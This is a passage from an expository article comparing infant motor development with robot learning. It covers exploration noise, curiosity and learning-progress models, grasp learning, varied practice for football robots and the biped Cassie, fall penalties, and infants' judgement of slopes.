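To test whether a robot learner could use this pattern, the researchers built noise whose β rose from 0.7 to 0.9 during training. They compared it with white noise and several kinds of noise of fixed smoothness on 12 simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, running and navigating a maze. They used two standard learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, and repeated training ten times for each of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm.

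The infant-like noise had the best average score, but the gains were small. It came first in only one of the 24 combinations, and its average was high because it rarely did badly. In paired runs it beat white noise 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With SAC it scored 0.21 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.19 for a constant β of 0.75 and −0.10 for white noise. Most of that gain therefore came from moderate smoothness, and the rise with age added little. With TD3 it scored 0.24, and white noise scored 0.23.

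The study also equates the infants' β, which describes how their limbs moved, with the robot noise, which alters the commands that produce movement. Because a limb's weight smooths out rapid changes in muscle force, an infant's commands may be less smooth than the movements in the videos. None of the 12 tasks involved grasping, and nobody has yet tried the noise on MIMo's growing body, though López and colleagues propose this as a next step.

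### Finding out what actions cause

In the late 1960s psychologists began tying a ribbon from an infant's arm or leg to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moved when the limb did. Infants from about two months old move more when the ribbon is attached. By five or six months they move the connected limb more than the others, often within the first minute. Infants in control groups, who see a mobile that moves just as often but independently of them, move less.

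The effect of linking infants' movements to a display is less robust than early reports suggested. In *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, infants of four, six and eight months had one arm linked to a display with sound. Overall, they were no more active than the controls, but their activity rose more during the session. Older infants were no more sensitive to the link than younger ones.

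Newborns may not yet be able to make such discoveries. In a 1999 experiment, a pacifier made a sound when an infant pressed it hard enough. Two-month-olds pressed differently when the pitch followed their pressure than when it was random, but newborns did not. Spisak, Benad and colleagues simulated seven possible causes of this change with age, including strength, fatigue and less noisy movement, in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*. They concluded that a growing memory was a key factor.

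*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) models the mobile experiment in more detail. Every simulated quarter of a second, a small neural network receives the four limbs' activity and the mobile's response, then outputs 600 muscle commands and a prediction of what the mobile will do next.

A separate table divides each limb's activity into ten levels and stores an "interest" value between 0 and 1 for each level. If the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, the interest in the levels just used jumps to 1, and if the prediction is right, that interest drops by 0.1. Training shifts each limb's activity towards the levels with the highest interest and also improves the predictions. The network therefore keeps making movements with unpredictable results until it can predict them. It gets no reward for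 moving the mobile.

In 20 simulated five-minute sessions, the limb connected to the mobile became more active than the others, as it does in infants. This took the network more than a minute, longer than it takes six-month-olds. The network also moved more than a control version whose mobile replayed movements from another session.

When an experimenter disconnects the mobile, some infants briefly move the limb more before they slow down. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, and only some studies have found it. A learner that predicts the effects of its movements could produce a burst because it still expects the mobile to move. When the mobile hangs still, the error makes the movement interesting again until the learner comes to expect stillness. In the simulations, a burst appeared in the average when the mobile's response was proportional to the limb's activity, but not when the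 mobile was simply on or off. Individual runs varied in both versions. Differences between infants and between set-ups could therefore explain the mixed findings in infants.

Spisak and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without learning from prediction errors, or without the pull towards interesting movements, the network never singled out the connected limb. It also needed a moderate amount of random noise in its movements. With almost none, all four limbs moved alike, so the network could not learn which one moved the mobile. With three times the normal amount, it had too little control over its limbs to learn much.

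These tests show what this network needs, but infants may produce the same behavior in another way. An earlier model by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues made no predictions. It repeated any movement that was followed by an effect, which was enough to make it prefer the connected limb. The preference alone therefore cannot show that infants predict the results of their actions. An extinction burst would be better evidence if it occurred reliably, but it is the least reliable of the findings.

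The model also has a weakness as a design for robots. The unconnected limbs had no consistent effect on the mobile, so the network could never predict the mobile from their movements, and its interest in those limbs stayed fairly high. A robot driven by surprise could spend hours watching blowing leaves because it would never learn to predict their motion.

### Choosing what to practise

Learning progress avoids this trap. It is the recent fall in a learner's prediction error, or the recent rise in its competence:

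learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate.

Suppose a robot can practise reaching for three toys, and has tried each of them 40 times.

| Toy | First 20 attempts | Last 20 attempts | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the hand | 19 successes (95%) | 19 successes (95%) | 0 |
| At the edge of reach | 4 successes (20%) | 9 successes (45%) | 25 points |
| On a shelf beyond reach | 0 successes | 0 successes | 0 |

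A robot that follows learning progress practises with the toy at the edge of its reach, whereas one that sought success would keep taking the close toy and one that sought failure would keep reaching for the toy on the shelf. Once the robot succeeds with the toy at the edge of its reach 95% of the time, progress falls to zero and it moves on. It still has to try the other toys occasionally, because a goal that is impossible today may become possible, as happens when an infant learns to sit.

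*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) describes a system in which a robot explores at two levels. At the higher level, the robot generates its own goals and prefers those where its competence is changing. At the lower level, it searches for actions that achieve the chosen goal.

In goal babbling, a robot chooses its own targets and tries to reach them. The alternative, motor babbling, sets the joints to random angles and records where the hand ends up. A seven-joint arm has millions of such combinations, many of which put the hand in the same place, but a table divided into a 20-by-20 grid has only 400 targets, and the robot needs just one good way to reach each. A robot using goal babbling picks a square, tries its best guess at the joint angles and records where the hand went. If it misses, it still learns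 how to reach the square it hit.

Baranes and Oudeyer found that exploring targets could be much faster than exploring joint positions when an arm had many redundant joints. This advantage depends on redundancy, so an arm with two joints would gain less. They also found that choosing targets by learning progress was more efficient than choosing them at random.

Other systems reward novelty. BabyBench is a set of challenges in which MIMo, the simulated infant, has to learn early infant behaviours without external rewards. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained MIMo to touch its own body. Their program gave 5 points for the first touch ever of a body part and 1 point for the first touch in each new attempt. Further touches earned less and less, and after about ten the program deducted points. It also gave bonuses for touching many parts and for using both hands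 equally.

In another direct comparison, a robot learner did better by starting with easy conditions. MIMo learned to touch 32 of 34 body parts when it started every attempt in the same pose for the first half of training and in varied poses for the second half. With the same amount of training, it learned to touch 26 parts when the starting pose never varied and 24 when the pose varied from the beginning.

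MIMo did less well on a second task, watching its own hands. It kept its left hand in view about 99% of the time and hardly ever looked at its right, although seeing both would have earned more points. Unlike the points for touch, the points for seeing a hand did not fall with repetition, and the random noise in MIMo's actions was too weak to lead it to the better solution. Rewarding learning progress might have helped, since MIMo had nothing left to learn about watching one hand.

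Counting touches alone is a poor way to tell whether a learner is exploring. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) describes a simulated infant that makes no movements of its own while a simulated adult holds it. Its hands touched its body about as often as real infants' hands do, but mostly where the adult's hold pressed them against it.

### Two models of learning to grasp

Oztop, Bradley and Arbib (2004), in *Infant grasp learning*, asked whether an infant who can already reach could learn to grasp by trial and error. Their simulated arm and hand repeat the same cycle:

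1. The model chooses a direction from which to approach the object, an angle for the wrist and a speed for closing the fingers. It usually favours choices that have worked before, but sometimes picks at random.
2. The hand moves to a point beside the object and then towards its centre.
3. If the hand touches the object, the fingers close by reflex.
4. The program calculates whether the fingers could hold the object steady without slipping. A stable or nearly stable grip earns a reward, which the researchers call the "joy of grasping". An unstable grip or a miss earns a small penalty.
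5. The reward makes the same choices, and similar ones, more likely next time.

The model learned to turn its palm towards the object without being instructed to. It mostly used whole-hand grips, which are easiest to find by accident, and occasionally gripped between thumb and fingers. When the researchers put a small cube on a table, it learned only fingertip grips from above, because its hand hit the table when wrapping round the cube. With the cube fixed underneath the table, it learned to grip from below. Oztop and colleagues conclude that the situations infants encounter, as well as their maturing brains, may help determine when fingertip grips appear.

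When the model had no information about a rod's orientation, it managed stable grips on six of ten horizontal rods, four of ten vertical ones and no diagonal ones. With that information, it learned to turn its hand to suit each rod. Infants improve in a similar way between five and nine months, so their improvement could come from better use of vision rather than better control of the hand.

In a final test, the model practised with an object at many points on a grid, then grasped it in 85 of 100 new places. Most of these places lay between the practice points, so the test shows that the model could generalize within the area it had practised in, but gives less evidence about places outside it. The simulation also left out gravity and how the object moves when the hand hits it. The results show that infants could learn to grasp without imitating anyone, but they don't show that infants actually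 learn this way.

Oztop and his co-authors programmed both the reach and the value of a good grip. Jonathan Juett and Benjamin Kuipers left more for their robot to learn. In *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space*, a physical robot arm learned to reach and then to grasp by detecting unusual events and trying to repeat them.

The robot first moved its arm to 3,000 random positions and stored the joint angles and a picture of the hand for each. The researchers then put blocks on the table. Most arm movements left the blocks where they were, but occasionally the hand bumped one. The robot compared pictures taken before and after each movement and sorted the results into a common group with no change and a rare group with a large change. It then tried to repeat the bumps, which had produced the large changes.

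To bump the block reliably, the robot looked for what its successful movements had in common. A bump was most likely when the stored picture of the hand overlapped the block in both position and depth. The robot then learned to choose the stored position closest to the block, and finally to adjust it slightly by comparing neighbouring positions.

Once the robot could reach blocks reliably, it began to grasp them occasionally. To imitate the infant grasp reflex, the gripper closed whenever a block broke a light beam between its fingers, and sometimes the block then moved with the hand. The robot treated this rare event as a new one to repeat. It learned to line up its approach with the gripper and to copy the wrist angle from its nearest successful grasp. The table gives its results for 40 block positions.

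| How the robot chose its movement | Hit the block | Grasped the block |
|---|---|---|
| Random stored position | 20% | 2.5% |
| Stored position that overlaps the block | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| Closest overlapping position | 77.5% | 5% |
| Closest position, with adjustment | 100% | 12.5% |
| Approach lined up with the gripper | 97.5% | 35% |
| Wrist angle copied from nearest success | 95% | 50% |

Reaching came before grasping here because accidental grasps were too rare to learn from until the robot could reach. They happened in one of 40 attempts at first and in five of 40 after it had learned to reach. Nobody had to program this order, unlike in the staged iCub training, where software lifted restrictions one by one. But Juett and Kuipers supplied the list of features the robot could compare and tested it on the same 40 positions throughout. Even then, it dropped or missed half the blocks, so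 the model explains how grasping might begin better than how it becomes skilled.

Both models depend on the reflex to get started. Infants may too, but they usually lose the reflex only about two months after their first grasps.

### Is infants' variability exploration or noise?

An infant who bangs a spoon on a table hits it differently each time. The infant might be exploring, or might be trying to repeat the same movement and failing. In *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development*, Gliga (2018) proposes testing whether variability increases when there is something new to learn. It should if it serves exploration, whereas noise from an immature nervous system should not depend on whether there is something to learn.

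Several experiments fit the first prediction. Newborns squeezed an object more often when its texture was new. Six-month-olds touched an object more when its temperature changed, but not when its colour did. Infants of 9 to 12 months banged objects more when the weight was new and turned them over more when the shape was new. Infants with brain damage often move in less varied ways than other infants, which suggests that variability is not only a sign of immaturity.

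These findings don't settle the matter, because a new object may also give an infant a new aim, and the extra variety could come from failed attempts to achieve it. Better evidence would show that infants who vary their movements more go on to learn more. Adults whose arm movements naturally varied more did learn to trace a curve better, but when Gliga reviewed the field, no study had shown a similar link in infants.

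Learning may depend less on whether variability is deliberate than on whether the learner registers its results. In the mobile model, plain random noise let the network find the connected limb. In another experiment that Gliga describes, a robot arm moved adults' arms along various paths, some of which counted as hits. These adults learned as much as others who made the movements themselves. But they already knew how to turn the feel of a movement into a command to repeat it, and a young infant may not. Deliberate variability would still have an advantage, because a learner could increase it when there was something to discover and reduce it when accuracy mattered.

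### Learning without one's own mistakes

A policy trained only on demonstrations does none of this exploring. It has few examples of what to do after a missed grasp. Its training penalizes any difference from the recorded movement, regardless of whether the action works, so an unusual grip that lifts a cup can score worse than a close copy that just misses it.

Better demonstrations can fill part of the gap. A person can deliberately record recoveries from missed grasps, or correct the robot while it makes its own attempts, as in the two-way tutoring that Fukushima and Tani tested. That tutoring made the robot's movements more consistent. It also put the corrections exactly where the robot went wrong, which may have helped too.

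Engineers can also use reinforcement learning after training a robot on demonstrations, so that it also learns from its own misses and recoveries. The robot can then outperform its demonstrators, because it is rewarded for lifting the cup rather than for copying them. The demonstrations provide the first successes, much as the reflex does in the two grasping models.

This kind of practice usually stays close to what the robot already does. If the demonstrators always took the cup by its handle, a little noise will produce slightly different handle grips but almost never a grip on the rim. Reward can also narrow behaviour when there were no demonstrations. Philipp, López and Triesch (2026), in *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, rewarded MIMo for rolling from its back onto its front. Most of the trained policies coordinated their limbs in more than one way, yet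 each of them rolled to only one side. Once a policy reliably earns its reward in one way, training does little to push it towards another, so an engineer who wants a robot to grip cups by the rim as well has to reward or demonstrate that separately.

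## Varied practice and the cost of errors

Karen Adolph's claim that varied, error-filled practice builds flexible skill is hard to test on infants, because every infant who learns to walk gets a great deal of varied practice, in which the conditions and movements change from one attempt to the next. Infants take over 2,000 steps in an hour of play, so a few extra minutes of laboratory training would add little. Adolph and her co-authors have therefore turned to simulated robots, whose practice researchers can control completely. Two of their studies support the claim, but in a third, a robot crossed each kind of obstacle best when it had practised only on that kind.

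### Football robots trained on infants' paths

*Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) used infants' walking paths to train simulated robot football players. The researchers filmed 90 infants aged about 11 to 20 months for 20 minutes each in a playroom and recorded where each step landed. They then joined four minutes of walking from each of 15 infants into an hour-long course. The robots had to follow this course across a football field, turning and stopping where the infants had.

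Each robot started with a walk engine, a program that works out where to put the feet and how to shift the body's weight. The engine has more than 40 settings, such as the height and duration of a step, and their starting values give a slow but stable walk. Training adjusted 25 of these settings by trial and error. *Design and Optimization of an Omnidirectional Humanoid Walk* (MacAlpine, Barrett and colleagues, 2012) describes a search program that generates a batch of sets of values, scores each set on the course, and centres the next batch on those that scored best.

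Three other teams trained on simpler paths. One walked in straight lines, pausing after every seven seconds, another in circles and the third in squares. A fifth team kept the starting settings. Each pair of teams then played 1,000 simulated ten-minute matches, with eleven robots a side. All the teams had the same kicking and teamwork skills, so only their walking could give a team an advantage.

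| Training course | Won | Drawn | Lost | Goals scored per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 | 2.43 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 | 1.03 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 | 1.21 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 400 | 3,600 | 0 |

The infant-trained team came first, but its margin varied widely by opponent. It outscored the untrained team by an average of 5.85 goals a match, the line-trained team by 2.74, the circle-trained team by 0.77 and the square-trained team by 0.25. The square-trained robots had practised little more than walking forward, turning corners and stopping, yet they nearly matched robots trained on an hour of infant walking when the two teams met. They did, however, beat the weaker teams by less than the infant-trained team did.

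The courses also differed in length. The infants' paths took an hour, while the ten straight walks and the pauses between them took a minute and a half, so each batch of settings got a much longer trial on the infants' paths. More rounds of search would probably not have helped the simpler regimens, which all ran for 300 rounds, since robots on geometric paths in earlier work had stopped improving after 200.

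A second tournament removed the difference in length. Ossmy and colleagues sorted the other 75 infants into five groups of 15 by how much their paths varied in shape, step direction and number of steps at a time, and by how often the infants started and stopped. Each group's paths made another hour-long course. The team trained on the group that scored fairly high on all four measures won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. The weakest infant-trained team had practised stepping in many directions and stopping often, but on paths of similar shape and length. It won 912 matches and lost 3,169, while a team trained on straight lines won none.

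The second tournament is the better evidence for variety, but it has two weaknesses. The groups may have differed in ways other than variety, such as how sharply the infants turned on average. The study also reports only one final set of settings for each team. A thousand matches measure precisely how well those settings play, but they don't show how much the settings would change if the researchers ran the search again.

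Football also favours some kinds of practice over others, because players constantly turn, stop and sidestep. In MacAlpine and Stone (2012), *Using Dynamic Rewards to Learn a Fully Holonomic Bipedal Walk*, a team that could move about equally fast in every direction beat another by an average of 3.27 goals a match. The losing robots, trained to walk in a line, were 76% faster going forward and might well have won a straight race, but they could hardly step sideways. MacAlpine and Stone conclude that quickness matters more than speed in this simulated league.

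MacAlpine and colleagues first trained a robot to push the ball as far as possible towards the goal in 30 seconds. It learned to push the ball 15 times as far as before, but it was unstable when it had to stop or circle round the ball, which the exercise rarely required. They replaced the exercise with a course of targets and stopping points, like the one Ossmy and colleagues later built from infants' paths. This result and the two tournaments suggest that varied practice prepares a robot for a varied task. The finding fits infants, whose play is also full of turns and stops, but it does not mean that variety improves every skill.

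Useful training paths don't have to come from infants. The team that won this league's real competition in 2017 also trained on a varied course, which its programmers chose by hand.

### The cost of a fall

The training program also had to put a price on falling. For each target on the course, the robot earned

reward = d × (T / t) − P

where d is the distance it travelled towards the target in metres, T is the time allowed and t is the time it took. If the robot did not arrive, t equalled T. P is a penalty that applied only if the robot fell, and its usual value was 5.

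Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Walking and falling*, tested what happens when this penalty changes. They trained the robot on the five infant courses from the second tournament, with penalties of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500, then tested it for an hour on the same course or one of the other four. They ran 100 independent simulations for each of the 125 combinations of training course, penalty and test course, 12,500 in all, so the results do not depend on a single lucky or unlucky search.

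On familiar courses, the robot walked farthest when it had trained with no penalty for falling and the shortest distance when it had trained with a penalty of 500. The same was true on unfamiliar courses, where penalties of 2.5 and 5 gave better results than 10. The robot also earned its best overall score after training without a penalty, even though the test deducted the usual five points for each fall.

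Ossmy and colleagues compared every pair of penalties. In eight of the ten pairs, the lower penalty had a significantly larger advantage on courses the robot had never walked than on familiar ones. A robot trained with a low penalty had therefore learned something more general than how to get around its training course.

The effect was small compared with the differences between individual runs. The study's statistics imply that the penalty explains only about 1.4% of the variation in distance on familiar courses, though even an effect this small is clear with 2,500 runs.

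An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty for falling can teach a robot to move less. Suppose a target is 3 metres away and the robot has seven seconds to reach it. If it walks slowly, it never falls and covers 2 metres, which earns 2 × 7/7 = 2 points. If it walks fast and stays upright, it reaches the target in five seconds and earns 3 × 7/5 = 4.2 points. If it walks fast and falls, it covers only 1 metre and earns 1 − P points, where P is the penalty.

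When the search first comes across the fast walk, the robot falls on half its attempts. The average reward is then

0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × (1 − P) = 2.6 − 0.5P.

After more practice it falls on one attempt in ten, and the average becomes 3.88 − 0.1P.

| Penalty for a fall | Slow walk | Fast walk at first | Fast walk after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
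| 10 | 2.0 | −2.4 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 2.0 | −247.4 | −46.1 |

With no penalty, the fast walk scores higher than the slow one from the start, so the search keeps it and improves it. With a penalty of 2.5, 5 or 10, the fast walk would eventually score higher than the slow walk, but its first version scores lower, so the search is likely to discard it. With a penalty of 500, even the practised version does far worse than standing still, which scores zero.

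Even when the penalty is zero, a fall lowers the robot's reward because the robot loses time and distance. In the example, it earns 1 point instead of 4.2. The study therefore shows that adding a penalty to the lost progress made this robot's learning worse, not that a robot learns best with no information about its falls.

### How infants respond to falling

Infants fall often, usually with little consequence. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, infants fell an average of 17 times an hour, or about once every 140 steps. They fall less as they gain experience. Ossmy and colleagues cite research in which infants rarely cried after a fall and went back to playing within two seconds. They moved around as much after falling as before, and they did not avoid the objects or places involved.

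Infants' bodies make falling less dangerous. Because infants are short, light and slow, a fall involves about one-eighteenth of the energy it would at adult size and walking speed. Infants also bend their knees and put out their hands as they fall, and they mostly land on their hands, legs or bottom. Only about 3% of infants have a fall that needs medical attention.

Infants can learn from falling, but they may need several falls. Joh and Adolph (2006), in *Learning from falling*, had children aged 15 to 39 months and adults walk into a foam pit with distinctive markings. Children in all five age groups needed several attempts before they learned to avoid falling, although more of the older ones learned after a single fall, as adults did. In everyday play, infants usually fall because they lose their balance or trip over their own feet. This can happen anywhere, so an infant who learned to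 avoid every place where it had fallen would soon have few places left to walk.

Larger errors do not necessarily teach children more, either. In *Prior Experience but Not Size of Error Improves Motor Learning* (Patrick, Musselman and colleagues, 2014), 22 children aged two to five walked on a treadmill with a separate belt for each leg. One belt became twice as fast as the other, either suddenly, which caused large errors, or over 12 to 15 minutes, which kept the errors small. The size of the errors made no difference to how much of the adjusted walk remained when the belts ran at the same speed again, which was the study's measure of learning. These errors came from unequal belt speeds and were not falls, but the result is evidence that a mistake does not have to be large to be useful.

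Ossmy and colleagues suggest that infants benefit from falls having minor consequences because they stay motivated to practise. Their robot simulations cannot confirm this, because the robot could not become discouraged and completed its training whatever the penalty for falling. The penalty did change which ways of walking the search kept. Falls with serious consequences might harm infants' learning in both ways, but the simulations are evidence only for the second.

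### One obstacle or several

Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*. They tested it in simulation on the slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges that psychologists use with infants. Cassie already had a "blind" controller that let it walk on flat ground without seeing it. A second network received a map of the ground up to 1.5 metres ahead and learned, through reinforcement learning, to correct the blind controller's movements.

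| Regimen | Ground in training | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% stairs and blocks, 20% ridges, 10% hills and flat ground | 110,000 |
| Several obstacles | 25% each of slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges | 110,000 |
| Combined | Half standard ground, half the four obstacles | 110,000 |
| Single obstacle | Only slopes, only drop-offs, only gaps or only bridges | 20,000 |

An iteration is one round of making attempts and then adjusting the network. The single-obstacle regimen produced four controllers, one for each obstacle. The tests raised the difficulty of each obstacle through 101 levels, for example from no gap to a gap one metre wide. Cassie made 50 attempts at each level, or 5,050 per obstacle.

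The controllers trained on a single obstacle did best on all four. On gaps, controllers from the other three regimens did no better than the blind controller. On bridges, they succeeded in fewer than 78% of attempts even at the easiest level, where the bridge was about a metre wide. Training on a mixture that included the test obstacles gave little advantage over the standard regimen, which did not include them, with drop-offs the clearest exception.

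Crowley and colleagues also looked for prospective adjustment, which means changing a movement before reaching an obstacle. Experienced infants slow down and shorten their steps as they approach a difficult obstacle. Cassie hardly changed its speed in the last two steps. In one case, it moved at about 0.83 metres a second at the easiest level and 0.76 at the middle one. It did adjust where it put its foot. After three of the regimens, its last step landed about 15 cm from the edge when there was no drop and about 8 cm away when the drop was high.

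### Why variety did not help Cassie

The several-obstacles regimen did worse even though it gave Cassie 27,500 iterations on each obstacle, more than the 20,000 that a single-obstacle controller received. Too little practice therefore cannot explain its results, and learning about one obstacle seems to have interfered with learning about another. Too little practice could partly explain the results of the combined regimen, which allowed only 13,750 iterations on each obstacle.

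Crowley and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small to learn all four obstacles, or that mixed training has to last longer. The obstacles do seem to need different strategies. The controller trained only on slopes started braking at gentler angles than the other controllers did, and it jumped on the steepest slopes. On gaps, Cassie had to launch itself forward. The study tested each controller at only one point in training, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Testing networks of several sizes at several points in training could distinguish between them.

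The reward probably explains why Cassie did not slow down. When Cassie trained only on the test obstacles, its instruction was always to walk straight ahead at 0.8 metres a second, and it lost reward when it deviated. Slowing down before a slope would increase its total reward only if doing so prevented a larger loss. The fixed heading may also have made bridges harder, because a robot that drifts towards the edge has to steer back. But the single-obstacle controllers had the same instruction, so the instruction cannot explain why they did better than the controller trained on several obstacles.

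The way the study tested Cassie also limits what it can show about general skill. It scored each single-obstacle controller on the obstacle it had trained on, which doesn't measure how well the controller adapts to new ones. Measuring that would require an obstacle that none of the controllers had practised on. The test of the controller trained on the standard regimen comes closest. That controller did better than the blind one on slopes and drop-offs, which resemble the hills, blocks and stairs it trained on, but not on gaps. What Cassie learned from varied ground therefore carried over only to similar ground.

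The mixture might also have worked better with a different schedule. Cassie met the four obstacles equally often, and the difficulty varied at random from the beginning. In *PRIOR* (2026), a humanoid robot also trains on four kinds of terrain at once, but the difficulty depends on how far the robot travels, to avoid the instability that very hard ground can cause early in training. In *TAGA* (2026), another humanoid robot spends 30% of its training on stepping stones, which demand the most precise footing, and only 5% on each of four kinds of stairs and slopes. Starting with easy conditions helped OpenAI's robot hand, so it might have helped Cassie too.

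Being able to make errors without damage was not enough to make Cassie adaptable. Because its body could not break in simulation, it learned to jump down high drop-offs and recover from near-falls, which would have damaged a real Cassie. Infants cannot do any of this, but they find other ways down and refuse obstacles they cannot cross. Crowley and colleagues suspect that infants are "learning to learn", that is, learning how to gather and use information about an obstacle, though their experiment did not test this idea.

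### Grasping after practice with random toys

Variety had clearer benefits in a grasping experiment. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, made 250 toys, each from one to five spheres, cuboids, cylinders or rings of random sizes. People steered a robot arm to grasp most of the toys, and a policy learned to imitate the recordings. The researchers then tested the policy on more than 60 everyday objects it had never practised with, each in 16 positions. It grasped them in 80% of attempts in simulation, after 2,500 demonstrations, and in 67% on a real arm, after 1,500.

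During training, the robot copied successful grasps and made no attempts of its own, although the paper's title suggests that it played. So a robot can learn to grasp unfamiliar objects from varied examples without learning from its own errors.

Niu and colleagues trained policies on sets of 1 to 1,000 toys. More toys helped, but each addition helped less than the one before. With enough demonstrations, policies trained on only 15 toys did well on new objects. The number of demonstrations and the policy's visual input both mattered more than the number of toys.

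| Policy, tested in simulation | New objects grasped |
|---|---|
| Sees only the target, 2,500 demonstrations | 80% |
| Same, but all the toys are red | 76% |
| Same as the first, but with 250 demonstrations | 57% |
| Sees the whole image, 2,500 demonstrations | 41–52% |

The people who made the demonstrations deliberately grasped each toy in different ways, so ten demonstrations with one toy could show several places to hold it. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the benefit of more demonstrations from that of more varied grasps.

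Restricting the policy's visual input made a larger difference than adding demonstrations. A separate program outlined the target in each image, and the policy received the target's appearance and position but nothing about its surroundings. With only 250 demonstrations, this policy did better than policies that received the whole image and had ten times as many. Without this restriction, a policy can connect a grasp with some accidental feature of the table or background, and it needs practice with varied backgrounds to learn that these features don't matter.

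The outline also spares the robot part of the task, since an infant has to work out where one object ends and the next begins without such help. In simulation, the outline came from the simulator and was always correct. For the real arm, the researchers labelled 200 pictures of toys by hand to train a program that finds the target. Even with the outline, adding two to five other objects to the table reduced success from 80% to 67%, whereas dimming the lights to 40% of normal reduced it by only about one percentage point.

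Some kinds of variety helped more than others. When the researchers left out all toys containing spheres, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 63% of the time, compared with about 72% when they left out any one of the other shapes. With 250 demonstrations, training only on five-piece toys gave 10% success, compared with 44% for training only on two-piece toys. Niu and colleagues think this is because few of the test objects have as many as five distinct parts.

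The policy could grasp test objects whose overall shape was not much like that of any toy. It grasped 76% of the objects closest in shape to one of the toys and 82% of the least similar objects, a difference well within the margin of error. It may have relied on simpler parts that toys and everyday objects share, such as a rounded side or a narrow edge.

π0-FAST, a larger vision-language-action model with broader training, did better still on the real arm. It had already trained on a large collection of robot recordings, including 75,000 from the same kind of set-up. It succeeded in 62% of attempts before any practice with the toys. Further training on the same 1,500 demonstrations raised this to 77%, even though the model had already been trained on far more than 250 objects.

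π0-FAST's broad experience did not help everywhere. After training on the simulated toys, it grasped only 4% of the test objects in simulation, where the images looked different from the real ones in its earlier training. On a humanoid robot's hand, which was probably also new to it, it managed 26%, compared with 51% for the policy that Niu and colleagues had trained from scratch.

### When variety helped

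Varied practice worked best when one skill, with small adjustments, could handle every condition. The football robots used a single set of settings for walking, turning and stopping, so the search had to find values that suited all three. A gripper can pick up many objects with much the same reach by adjusting its angle or opening. Cassie had to brake, launch and steer carefully to get past its obstacles, and these skills have less in common. This difference could explain why variety helped in the first two cases and not in the third, although none of the studies tested it directly.

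The practice also has to vary in the same ways as the task. Practice at turning and stopping prepared robots for football, and practice with simple shapes prepared a robot arm for household objects. Moving a cup between demonstrations does not prepare a policy for a different table, so an engineer has to change the table as well, or hide it from the policy as Niu and colleagues did.

A learner needs enough practice in new conditions to benefit from them. For a robot that learns by imitation, it may be better to demonstrate many different grasps on 15 toys than a single grasp on each of several hundred. For a robot that learns by trial and error, a high penalty for failure can eliminate a promising movement before the robot has had time to improve it.

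Finally, the reward has to allow for different responses. A robot can practise on slopes of every angle and still not learn to slow down before the steep ones if it loses more reward by slowing down than it saves.

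## Skills that fail when the body or the scene changes

Infants learn to hold back at the top of a slope that is too steep for them, whereas the robot Cassie hardly changed its speed. Infants can apply what they learn to slopes they have never seen, but they seem to carry little of it over from crawling to walking. An infant who judges a new slope well after months of crawling may walk straight over its edge a few weeks later. Engineers can change a robot's surroundings and its body separately, so they can test whether its skills also carry over better to new surroundings than to a new body.

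### Finding each infant's limit

An affordance is an action that a surface or object makes possible for a particular body. A 20° slope can afford crawling to one infant but not another, so testing every infant on the same slope would confuse how well they crawl with how well they judge what they can crawl on. Researchers therefore find the steepest slope each infant can manage, then test whether the infant avoids steeper ones.

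*Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) used this method with 26 crawlers and 25 walkers, all 12 months old. The two groups had similar crawling experience, 3.6 and 3.0 months on average, but the walkers had been walking for only 1.3 months. Each infant started on a flat platform above a carpeted section that tilted from 0° to 50° in 2° steps. An experimenter stayed alongside to catch any infant who fell.

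The slope became 6° steeper after each success and 4° gentler after two failures in a row, and a refusal counted as a failure. Suppose a new walker manages 4° and 10°, then falls twice at 16°. The infant next manages 12°, falls twice at 18° and twice at 14°, manages 10°, falls twice more at 16° and manages 12° again. The infant's limit is 12°, because it succeeded there and failed at 14°, 16° and 18°.

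The researchers then tested each infant on slopes chosen by their difficulty relative to that limit:

relative difficulty = angle of the slope − infant's own limit.

A slope 10° beyond the limit is 22° for the walker in the example and 30° for a crawler who can manage 20°. Every infant also faced slopes of 4° and 50°. The last two columns of the table give the study's results.

| Test slope | Angle for a crawler with a 20° limit | Angle for a walker with a 12° limit | Crawlers attempted | New walkers attempted |
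|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very gentle | 4° | 4° | 92% | 99% |
| 10° below own limit | 10° | 2° | 75% | 97% |
| At own limit | 20° | 12° | 33% | 89% |
| 10° above own limit | 30° | 22° | 15% | 75% |
| Steepest | 50° | 50° | 2% | 58% |

No infant succeeded on slopes 10° above the limit, so every attempt there was an error. The new walkers made that error five times as often as the crawlers. The crawlers' mistakes were mostly from being too cautious: they refused a quarter of the slopes that were well within their ability.

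These figures combine trials in which mothers encouraged their infants with trials in which mothers discouraged them. Discouragement helped the new walkers a little, but they still stepped onto the 50° slope 48% of the time. Those with more walking experience did so less often.

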